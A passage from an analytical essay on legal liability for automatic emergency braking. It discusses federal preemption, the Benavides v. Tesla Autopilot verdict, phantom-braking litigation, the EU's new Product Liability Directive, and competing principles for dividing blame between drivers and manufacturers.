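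*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned a rear inner seat, for which the federal standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt. The Department of Transportation had allowed the choice mainly because it thought requiring shoulder belts wouldn't be worth the cost. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because a judgment about costs doesn't by itself show that the government meant to stop juries from reaching a different judgment.

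FMVSS 127 is more like the standard in *Williamson*. It sets a minimum and doesn't try to keep both weaker and stronger systems on the road. In a March 2020 proposal on automated vehicles, NHTSA said that the proposed rule, like many of its rules, set only a minimum and that state law could demand more. By that reasoning, a pedestrian hit at 75 km/h could argue that the car should have braked, even though the standard's pedestrian tests only go up to 65 km/h.

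Some claims would still conflict with the standard. A driver hurt after a false activation might argue that the car was defective because it had no off switch. FMVSS 127 forbids an ordinary off switch, so the manufacturer couldn't satisfy both the jury and NHTSA. A claim that the warning symbol should have been yellow would fail for the same reason, since the standard requires red. The driver could still argue that the software should have recognised a shadow, because the standard doesn't require a car to brake for shadows.

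The years before the deadline are harder to assess. A manufacturer might argue that the proposed delay is a federal decision to give it more time. If NHTSA delays the standard because compliance is difficult or expensive, *Williamson* suggests that lawsuits can go ahead. The manufacturer would have a better argument if NHTSA concluded that rushed systems would brake dangerously often, a safety reason for waiting, as in *Geier*.

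### The system did not brake

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known case about a car that detected an obstacle and didn't stop, although it is only partly about AEB. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h), then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

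The car went past a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that watching the road was his job, but said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and its AEB never braked. McGee had received a message 66 seconds before the crash that cruise control wouldn't brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot shut down with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, for no recorded reason.

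At one point the car detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 62 mph needs about 48 metres to stop, so immediate full braking would have stopped it before the sign. A warning at that moment would have been less useful, because a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked just as hard would still have passed the sign at about 48 mph.

The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled AEB. They agreed that McGee had pressed it no more than 20%, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. Tesla also argued that its AEB was designed for a vehicle ahead in the same lane and couldn't be expected to respond to the side of a parked one.

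Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' crash reconstruction expert, never firmly concluded that AEB should have activated. Mary Cummings, their expert on autonomous systems, said that the car had malfunctioned, but she couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the braking or AEB had failed by itself. Bloom let her testify anyway, because the consumer-expectation test doesn't require an expert to explain how the software should have worked. That part of the ruling could help many other claimants, since outsiders can rarely work out why a manufacturer's software didn't act.

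The plaintiffs had stronger evidence about Autopilot itself. According to Tesla's manual, its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could use it on a two-lane rural road. General Motors already restricted its system by location, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. Autopilot checked the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking for a phone. It had also locked the driver out for inattention 23 times in the three months that McGee owned the car. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

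Tesla's best argument was that Autopilot hadn't caused the crash. Both experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and disabling Autopilot wouldn't have kept his foot off the accelerator. Bloom answered that an injury can have several causes. A jury could reasonably find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, and that his complacency was a substantial factor in the crash. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party, so Tesla couldn't say that the person harmed had misused the car.

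### The *Benavides* verdict and appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the compensation is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the total losses at about $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported.

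In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's statements or evidence of dissimilar crashes. If the verdict stood, Tesla wanted the total compensation cut to at most $69 million, making its 33% share about $23 million. Bloom refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

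Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' case as a demand for three missing features: a limit on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that no car made in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more phantom braking.

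That objection is much stronger for the third feature than for the first. General Motors had shown that limits on location were feasible, but Tesla said the experts couldn't name a system that would have stopped the car. The warning about phantom braking is also fair, since parked cars line most streets. But a good system should be able to distinguish a car about to leave the end of a road at 100 km/h from one passing a row of parked cars.

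The punitive damages may be the part of the verdict most at risk. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the whole judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The compensation was $42.6 million, so the limit would be about $128 million. In August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending.

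Even if the verdict survives, it is weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary AEB case. Without Autopilot, the plaintiffs would have lost their evidence about complacency, lockouts and unsuitable roads. Their case would have rested on the system's failure to brake, even though the driver was pressing the accelerator and experts couldn't say exactly what had gone wrong.

### The car braked for nothing

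A person injured after a false activation can bring an ordinary design claim, but most of the litigation has been over financial loss. Owners argue in class actions that they paid too much for a car whose brakes they can't trust. The loss per car is usually too small to justify a separate lawsuit, so the owners need a court to let them sue together.

Owners of Honda CR-Vs and Accords brought such a case in California in 2018, and a Tesla owner filed a proposed class action there in 2022. The main difficulty is showing that all the owners' cars share one defect. In the Nissan litigation, a federal trial court in Tennessee had allowed owners in ten states to sue as classes over false activations, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court set that decision aside in November 2024. Because Nissan had changed the software several times, the trial court had to examine more closely whether the cars shared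 a defect. It also had to check that the owners' expert evidence was reliable before using it.

This reasoning is sound, but it gives manufacturers an advantage. A company that frequently updates its software can argue that each version is a different product, even if drivers notice no improvement. Owners could answer with braking logs that show similar false activations before and after an update, but the manufacturer usually holds those logs.

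NHTSA can act without proving that anybody overpaid. It investigates possible safety defects and can order a recall, which repairs the cars but doesn't compensate injured people. In 2019 it began reviewing a petition about false activations in the Nissan Rogue. In February 2022 it began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. It also opened an investigation into Honda CR-Vs and Accords that month, and in April 2024 it moved the Honda investigation to a more detailed stage covering about 3 million vehicles.

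Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake when they shouldn't. The Tesla complaints amounted to about one for every 1,200 cars, but many drivers never report a false activation, and some who complain may not have noticed a real hazard that the car braked for. An investigation therefore doesn't establish a defect, and a manufacturer can dispute both how often false activations happen and how dangerous they are.

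The cause is sometimes much clearer. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to its Full Self-Driving test software caused false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking. Tesla fixed the problem with another update. A federal rule of evidence generally stops claimants from using a repair made after an injury to prove a defect, even when the repair, like this update, seems to show that a safer design was possible. The rule exists so that manufacturers don't delay repairs for fear of helping the people suing them.

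### The name or advertising promised too much

A driver who buys a car because of a false statement about its brakes may have a claim for misrepresentation, but a pedestrian the car hits usually doesn't. In *Benavides*, Bloom dismissed the claim for negligent misrepresentation because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the statement, and neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said.

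Tesla's advertising still mattered because it affected the other claims. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everybody knows that driving without looking is dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida considered the narrower question of whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Musk had made optimistic predictions about self-driving. In a Tesla survey, nearly 7% of respondents thought the name "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself.

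There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he didn't think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would understand, so the statements were relevant even if he had never heard them. McGee described Autopilot as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes.

Tesla's manual contradicted this impression. It warned drivers never to depend on AEB, and said it was designed to make impacts less severe rather than to avoid them. McGee hadn't read the manual. Bloom still left the warning claim to the jury, because Tesla provided the manual on the car's touchscreen and Cummings had testified that it was hard to access. The messages on the display told drivers to pay attention but not what could happen if they didn't, so Bloom considered them instructions rather than adequate warnings.

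Regulators can also act against a misleading name before anyone is hurt. California did so over Tesla's marketing of Autopilot, though Claims Journal reported that by February 2026 Tesla had avoided having to halt sales there. With AEB, the more common problem may be that different systems share a name, as Volvo's two collision warnings do. A driver whose car only gives a warning may then wait for it to brake.

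A manual that tells drivers to expect little from automatic emergency braking (AEB) will also become less useful as a defence. Once FMVSS 127 is binding, a car will have to avoid touching the test mannequin across a range of speeds. A manufacturer could still warn that AEB will not prevent every crash, but it could hardly claim that the system wasn't designed to prevent any crashes.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

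Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law written before software controlled car brakes. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, although a car may count as a new product if a software update substantially modifies it.

Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private manufacturer, because a directive binds the state. The claim would depend on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

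The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside the car or as a later download. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and its ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory if the brakes became unsafe because of a later update under its control, or because it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

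Liability under the directive is strict, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is hard when the manufacturer has the code and records. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In a braking case, this might include the detector's scores for the pedestrian, the threshold and the software version.

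Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

An emergency stop on an empty road in clear weather looks like an obvious malfunction. Failure to brake for a pedestrian at night usually doesn't, because it may reflect the sensors' known limits. A claimant in the pedestrian case may be able to use a further presumption for technically complex cases. It applies if proving the defect or its role in the injury would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions.

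The directive's rule on shared fault could matter even more, because a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink when a third party also contributed to the harm. If the *Benavides* crash had happened under these rules, and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have sought a contribution from McGee. In Florida it owed only its 33% share of the compensation. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of the Florida award.

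In Germany, an injured pedestrian will usually find it easier to claim from the car keeper's insurer, which has to pay without proof of a defect. The directive may therefore be most useful to that insurer, which can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The directive covers injury and damage to other property, but not a defective car's loss of value, so owners whose only complaint is phantom braking cannot claim under it.

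### When the supplier of a component is liable

Carmakers often buy their cameras and detection software from suppliers. The carmaker is liable for the finished car no matter who made the part, so a liable supplier normally becomes a second defendant alongside the carmaker.

Under the directive, the supplier of a defective component is liable if the carmaker integrated it or authorised its integration, and it made the car defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the car's design or the carmaker's instructions. American courts commonly follow a similar rule. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and that integration made the car defective.

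The table applies these rules to a detector that a supplier sells to a carmaker. In every row, the carmaker is liable if the car as a whole is defective.

| What went wrong | Is the supplier also liable? |
|---|---|
| The detector gives a clearly visible pedestrian a very low score | Yes, if this makes the detector defective |
| The detector meets its specification, but the carmaker sets the braking threshold too high | Probably not |
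| The carmaker connects a detector sold only for a warning chime to the brakes | Probably not, unless the supplier helped |
| The supplier's engineers help the carmaker choose a dangerous threshold | Quite possibly, especially under the American rule |

A supplier that argues its software "only predicts" has a partial defence. It can avoid responsibility for a braking threshold that it didn't choose, but a prediction can itself be defective. If the software deletes half-hidden pedestrians before the carmaker's braking software can consider them, the supplier can't blame the threshold when the car fails to brake. It could still defend itself by proving that the carmaker specified the cut-off for deleting them.

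Contracts between the companies can determine who ends up bearing the cost, but they can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive. The contracts may also affect the evidence. A supplier that wants to rely on the carmaker's specification needs to keep that specification and the test results for the version it delivered.

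## Whether liability should follow the decision to brake

The law holds drivers liable for carelessness, manufacturers for defects and, in Germany, keepers simply for having a car on the road. A single principle would be tidier: whoever decided whether to brake pays for the result. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever decides whether to brake should answer for the result.
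2. When the car only warns, the driver decides.
3. When the car brakes automatically, the designer decided in advance by setting the threshold.
4. Liability should therefore move from driver to manufacturer as cars take over more of the braking.

Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023) draw a similar conclusion from how people judge crashes, writing in *Human and machine drivers* that "driver-centric tort law needs to be control-centric".

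The first premise doesn't account for drivers who are liable because they made no decision about braking, such as one who is reading a message when a pedestrian steps out. A defender of the premise can reply that this driver decided to read the message. That is true, but liability then no longer follows the decision to brake. It could equally follow the driver's choice of speed or the manufacturer's choice of camera. Most crashes involve several such decisions, and a court can't use the principle to choose among them.

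The second premise leaves out the manufacturer's part in a warning. Engineers choose whether and when the chime sounds. In the earlier timing example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs the warning about 2.3 seconds before impact, so a warning one second before impact comes too late for the driver to decide whether to brake. A paper from Brookings, an American research institute, anticipates such a lawsuit over cars that share the driving with a person. The injured person would argue that the car should have alerted the driver sooner, and the manufacturer would answer that the notice was long enough or that expensive new sensors would have added too little time to matter.

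One defence of the premise is that the driver could see the road and didn't need a warning. This is a good defence when the pedestrian was in plain view. But then the driver is liable for not looking, just as in a car with no warning system, and the decision to brake was already theirs without the warning.

A manufacturer would have only a weak objection to the third premise if it said that its engineers never considered this particular pedestrian. Engineers who chose the invented middle setting would know that it misses 5 dangerous encounters in 100, and would have accepted those misses without knowing which pedestrians would be involved. A more serious problem with the premise is that automatic emergency braking (AEB) adds to the driver's duty to brake without replacing it, so the designer decided only what the car would do if the driver did nothing.

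The law can also make the manufacturer liable without reducing the driver's liability, contrary to what the conclusion assumes. Under the EU's new directive, the maker of a defective car can owe the victim full compensation while the driver is liable too. The conclusion is more plausible for cars that do all the driving. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose a new legal regime for the era of such cars, but expect liability to stay focused on drivers during a "long transition".

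### Failing to brake and braking wrongly

The argument that liability should follow the decision to brake is stronger for false activations than for missed detections. If a car brakes for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, nobody in the front car chose to brake, and the crash would not have happened without the system. When the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, the driver has also failed to brake, and the pedestrian would have been no better off without the system.

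The common law makes a similar distinction for strangers. A passer-by usually has no duty to rescue a drowning swimmer, but may be liable for making matters worse. A manufacturer is more like a lifeguard, though, because it sold the protection and US law will soon require it to provide that protection.

Treating the two errors differently would also affect where manufacturers set the threshold. In the earlier invented example, a missed detection did 200 times as much harm as a false activation. Suppose the manufacturer pays for all the harm from false activations but only a third of the harm from missed detections, roughly the share the *Benavides* jury assigned to Tesla.

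| Setting | Harm from false activations | Harm from missed detections | Total harm | Manufacturer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 | 1,100 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| Sensitive | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,133 |

The cautious setting is cheapest for the manufacturer, although it misses ten more dangerous encounters than the middle setting. The middle setting becomes cheaper only when the manufacturer pays for more than 45% of the harm from missed detections. If the manufacturer paid for none of that harm, selling cars without AEB would be cheapest.

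Making the manufacturer fully liable to the victim doesn't necessarily solve this, because a manufacturer that pays everything and then recovers two thirds from the driver's insurer still bears only a third of the cost. The effect is probably weaker than the table suggests, since manufacturers also care about ratings, regulation and reputation, but it is still in the wrong direction.

### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

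Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) cover the idea in their survey of the economics of accident law.

The usual alternative is the Learned Hand test, named after another American judge. Under this test, people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a better night camera costs $50 per car and prevents one $2 million injury for every 20,000 cars. The expected saving is $100 per car, so leaving the camera out is negligent. A court has to know the price, the probability and the harm to reach that answer.

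Calabresi and Hirschoff compare this test, and a reversed version that examines the victim's precautions, with their own test for strict liability. Under their test, a court asks which party was in the best position to weigh the costs and act on the result, instead of weighing the costs itself. It then makes that party pay.

For the braking threshold, that party is clearly the manufacturer, which has the error rates and can change the software. If it paid in full for both kinds of error, it would have reason to choose the middle setting on its own, and no jury would have to decide how many false activations are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian. This is an advantage over the risk-utility test, under which two juries could find both settings defective. But the incentive depends on people claiming for the harm they suffer, and hardly anyone sues when a false activation has only frightened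 them.

Watching the road takes almost no effort, so the driver is the cheapest cost avoider when a crash is caused by reading messages. *Horse Cases, the Cheapest Cost Avoider Rule, and Liability* (Barabander, 2021) finds that American courts judge accidents with horses by what the owner and the rider each knew and could control. By that standard, the manufacturer is almost always the cheapest cost avoider at Levels 4 and 5. With AEB, the manufacturer knows more about the system's faults, but the driver has more control until the last second. Calabresi's principle therefore assigns responsibility separately for each precaution, making the driver liable for inattention and the manufacturer liable for a poor detector.

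Under negligence liability, manufacturers may overspend on safety if they expect courts to demand too much, and underspend if courts rely on industry custom, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. Industry custom would have been a low standard for AEB, as IIHS's tests of 2023 models showed.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about people blamed for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

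One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and never recovered. The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A bad handover therefore can't count as a fault in the autopilot, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

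Collision warnings could have the same effect. A chime can meet every requirement for pitch and loudness and still come too late for the driver to stop. If the crash report records only that the car gave a warning, it will appear that the driver had time to stop but didn't.

Elish writes about how people perceive blame, which she thinks can influence official reports and the law, but she doesn't propose a rule of liability. She also doesn't claim that the operator always gets the blame. When the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators couldn't tell that anything was wrong. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

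The idea fits a driver supervising a Level 2 system better than a driver with AEB, who is driving the car and has every reason to watch the road. It fits false activations fairly well, though. Elish discusses Google's test cars, which other drivers kept hitting from behind. Those drivers took the blame, although the test cars may have been driving in ways that people didn't expect. After a false activation, German and New York courts also start by presuming that the driver behind is at fault.

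### Insurance first, recovery later

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates paying the victim from deciding who was at fault. The insurer of a self-driving car compensates the injured person, who doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer. Parliament could extend this approach to AEB, and Germany's rule for keepers already has much the same effect.

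An injured pedestrian would no longer need to know whether the driver or the software failed. The insurer is also better placed to find out. An insurer with 500 claims involving the same car model might notice that the car's detector fails at dusk, which no single claimant could do.

This approach is weakest at the recovery stage. If a claim is worth £20,000 and an expert reconstruction costs £50,000, the insurer won't pursue the manufacturer, and drivers will bear the cost through their premiums. Insurers could put some pressure on manufacturers by charging more to insure models that hit more people. The approach also determines only who pays first, so a court still needs another principle to decide whether the insurer can recover its money.

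### Formal rules of responsibility

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. They worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in by traffic can't prevent others from hitting it. The rules were meant to match how people interpret the law, avoid making cars so timid that they block traffic, and allow engineers to prove that a car complies.

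The rule for following another car shows how this works. If the follower doesn't speed up before reacting, the minimum safe gap is

v × r + v² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2c)

where v is the follower's speed, r its response time and b the braking it can be relied on to apply. The front car's speed is u, and c is the hardest it might brake. For the two cars in the earlier rear-end example, the formula gives about 21 metres. The driver behind was following at only 15 metres and is therefore at fault, because the rule already allows for sudden braking. It makes no difference that the car in front braked for a shadow.

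For pedestrians, the model depends on what a road user can reasonably assume. A car passing parked vans must allow for somebody stepping out at a reasonable speed, but not at any speed. If a pedestrian could appear 30 metres ahead, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only from 47 km/h or less. This driver would be going too fast at 50 km/h, but would be blameless at that speed with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, which raises the limit to nearly 52 km/h.

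A difference of 0.3 seconds in the assumed reaction time thus decides who was at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has to settle such values with regulators. Once these are settled, the rules would make disputes more predictable, but choosing the values is still a judgement about reasonable care, made in advance and for everyone.

The model is even less useful for AEB, because it assigns fault between road users and treats each car as a single unit. It can show that the car should have stopped, but not whether the driver or the manufacturer should pay. It also excludes hardware failures and software bugs, which other safety standards cover.

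### Whether a manufacturer gains by calling an output a warning

If liability followed the decision to brake, manufacturers would have a reason to present their systems as warnings. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, reports that carmakers already argue similarly that the driver is fully responsible when driver assistance fails, because it requires constant human oversight. She thinks this is probably wrong, both as a matter of law and in principle. Product liability already allows courts to share responsibility, and manufacturers have worked hard to persuade the public to trust their systems.

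If a car brakes by itself, the manufacturer gains little by calling the system a warning in the manual, because the car can still cause a rear-end collision. Selling a car that only warns is more useful to the manufacturer, since the car can't brake for a shadow. But the manufacturer then risks a claim like the one in *Varela*, that leaving out automatic braking was a defect.

Leaving safety to the customer is not a complete defence either. Trial Magazine, a publication for American trial lawyers, describes a case in which the manufacturer of a dockboard, a ramp for loading lorries, had offered a safety device as an option. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer "may not delegate its duty to design a reasonably safe product". The cost of making the device standard was for the jury to weigh.

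A warning helps the manufacturer most as evidence against the driver. Suppose the harm is $10 million, and a jury raises the driver's share from 60% to 80% after seeing a record of an early warning. Under a rule like Florida's, the manufacturer's share of the compensation falls from $4 million to $2 million. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective car still owes the victim the full amount, and the warning helps only when the manufacturer seeks a contribution from the driver. How much manufacturers can gain from warnings therefore depends more on how a country divides damages than on what they call the system's output.

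### Whom people blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read invented stories in which a main driver drove while a second driver monitored and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second failed to swerve away. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death.

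When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more.

| Study | People in the analysis | Material | Extra blame on the human when both erred (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Stories with a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
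| 4 | 375 | Imitation news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation news articles, nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

People seem to blame a machine less when it shares the driving with a human. In the first study, a machine that failed as the backup scored 68 for blame when the main driver was also a machine, but 53 when the main driver was human.

Awad and Levine expected juries to be too lenient with manufacturers after such crashes, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed to compensate. The fifth study only weakly supports that expectation. It used the same kind of material as the fourth, but the difference was only a quarter as large, so much of the earlier effect may have come from relying on paid online participants. A gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is unlikely to decide many verdicts.

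A car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) resembles the version of the story in which a human is the main driver and a machine is the backup. When that machine intervened wrongly, participants blamed the car more than the human, which suggests that people will have little sympathy for manufacturers over false activations. The comparison is loose because the machine in the story swerved into someone, whereas AEB only brakes.

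Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, examined whether people blame a driver less if he or she could hardly have prevented the crash. The 250 participants each read about a car that had been driving itself for a long time and suddenly needed the driver to take over. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to respond, but didn't blame the driver any less. They held the manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, by about 56 points out of 100. Whether the driver had chosen to look at a screen or had been daydreaming made no clear difference.

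Zhai and colleagues found that people held the driver less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because the driver seemed to have less control. But in *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation* (2019), 37.4% of the students surveyed still blamed the driver of a fully automated car, who has no control over it. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, attribute such blame to an expectation that people who use these cars should foresee what might happen.

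Professional duty may have a similar effect. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about crashes of self-driving ambulances (*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, 2026). For ordinary journeys, 21 held the crew mainly responsible, although the crew didn't have to touch the wheel or pedals. The sample is small, and the questions didn't describe how the crash happened.

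Other findings are less favourable to manufacturers. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. This is compatible with the earlier results because the study compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone, so there was no human beside the machine to share the blame.

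Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, list several things that could turn jurors against a manufacturer, including hindsight, exaggerated safety claims, secrecy and the manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis. The last is a problem for AEB because manufacturers need a cost-benefit analysis to set a sensible braking threshold. Valuing one injured pedestrian at 200 needless stops is good engineering, but a document that does so would look terrible in court. The *Benavides* jury awarded heavy punitive damages against Tesla even though it put most of the responsibility on the driver.

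These experiments show that when people assign blame, they consider who should have been paying attention and who should have seen the danger coming, as well as who made the decision. Supporters of the principle therefore can't claim that it is just common sense, though it could still be right, since popular intuitions may be unfair.

### One crash with five set-ups

A driver is reading a message while travelling at 50 km/h on a dry street. A pedestrian steps into the road 35 metres ahead and freezes. The driver looks up a second later, takes another 1.5 seconds to react, and reaches the brake just as the car hits the pedestrian. An attentive driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would have stopped about 2 metres short of the pedestrian.

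- **No system:** the car hits the pedestrian at about 50 km/h.
- **Warning only:** a chime sounds 0.6 seconds after the pedestrian steps out. The driver brakes 1.5 seconds later, but hesitantly, at 4 m/s². The car hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h.
- **Brake assist:** the chime and the driver's response are the same, but the car doubles the braking force. It hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h.
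- **Automatic braking that fails:** the detector doesn't recognise the pedestrian, so the car neither warns nor brakes. It hits the pedestrian at about 50 km/h.
- **Automatic braking that the driver overrides:** after the same chime, the car starts full braking one second before impact, early enough to stop. About 0.6 seconds later, the startled driver stamps on the accelerator instead of the brake, which cancels the braking. The car speeds up at 3 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

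The table applies each principle to the five versions. It extends the 2018 Act's approach to cars the Act doesn't cover. Elish doesn't propose a rule of liability, so her column shows where she might expect unfair blame to fall.

| Set-up | Whoever decided | Cheapest cost avoider | Risk of unfair blame (Elish) | Insurer first | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | Driver | Driver; also the manufacturer if AEB was cheap to fit | Low | Insurer pays; may recover if leaving out AEB was a defect | The car |
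| Warning only | Driver | Driver; also the manufacturer if AEB was cheap to add | Some, if people treat the late chime as a fair chance to stop | Insurer pays; may recover if the design was defective | The car |
| Brake assist | Driver for braking late; manufacturer for the braking force | Driver | Low | Insurer pays; probably can't recover | The car |
| Automatic braking fails | Manufacturer | Driver for reading; manufacturer if better detection was cheap | Some, if nobody examines the detector | Insurer pays; may recover from the manufacturer | The car |
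| Driver overrides | Driver | Driver for reading; manufacturer if a safer override was cheap | High | Insurer pays; may recover if the override was defective | The car |

In the first row, the manufacturer's liability depends partly on which other cars its car is compared with. Marquette Law School's *As We Approach our Autonomous Future*, written about an earlier stage of *Varela*, asks whether courts should compare a car with the safest ones on the road or with a typical older one. In the third row, brake assist only helped, so it would be odd to hold the manufacturer liable because its system chose how hard to brake.

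The fourth row is the hardest case for the idea that liability follows the decision. The driver's conduct and the pedestrian's injury are the same as in the first row, but the manufacturer bears the whole loss because the car had a system that didn't work. Under this rule, a driver could escape liability for reading at the wheel by buying a car with AEB. Calabresi's principle avoids this because it can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible, each for the precaution they could easily have taken.

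In the last row, the driver pressed the accelerator and cancelled a stop that would have saved the pedestrian. If liability follows the decision to brake, the driver bears the whole loss. But the driver was trying to brake, and only the engineer who designed the override deliberately chose to let a sudden stamp on the accelerator cancel an emergency stop.
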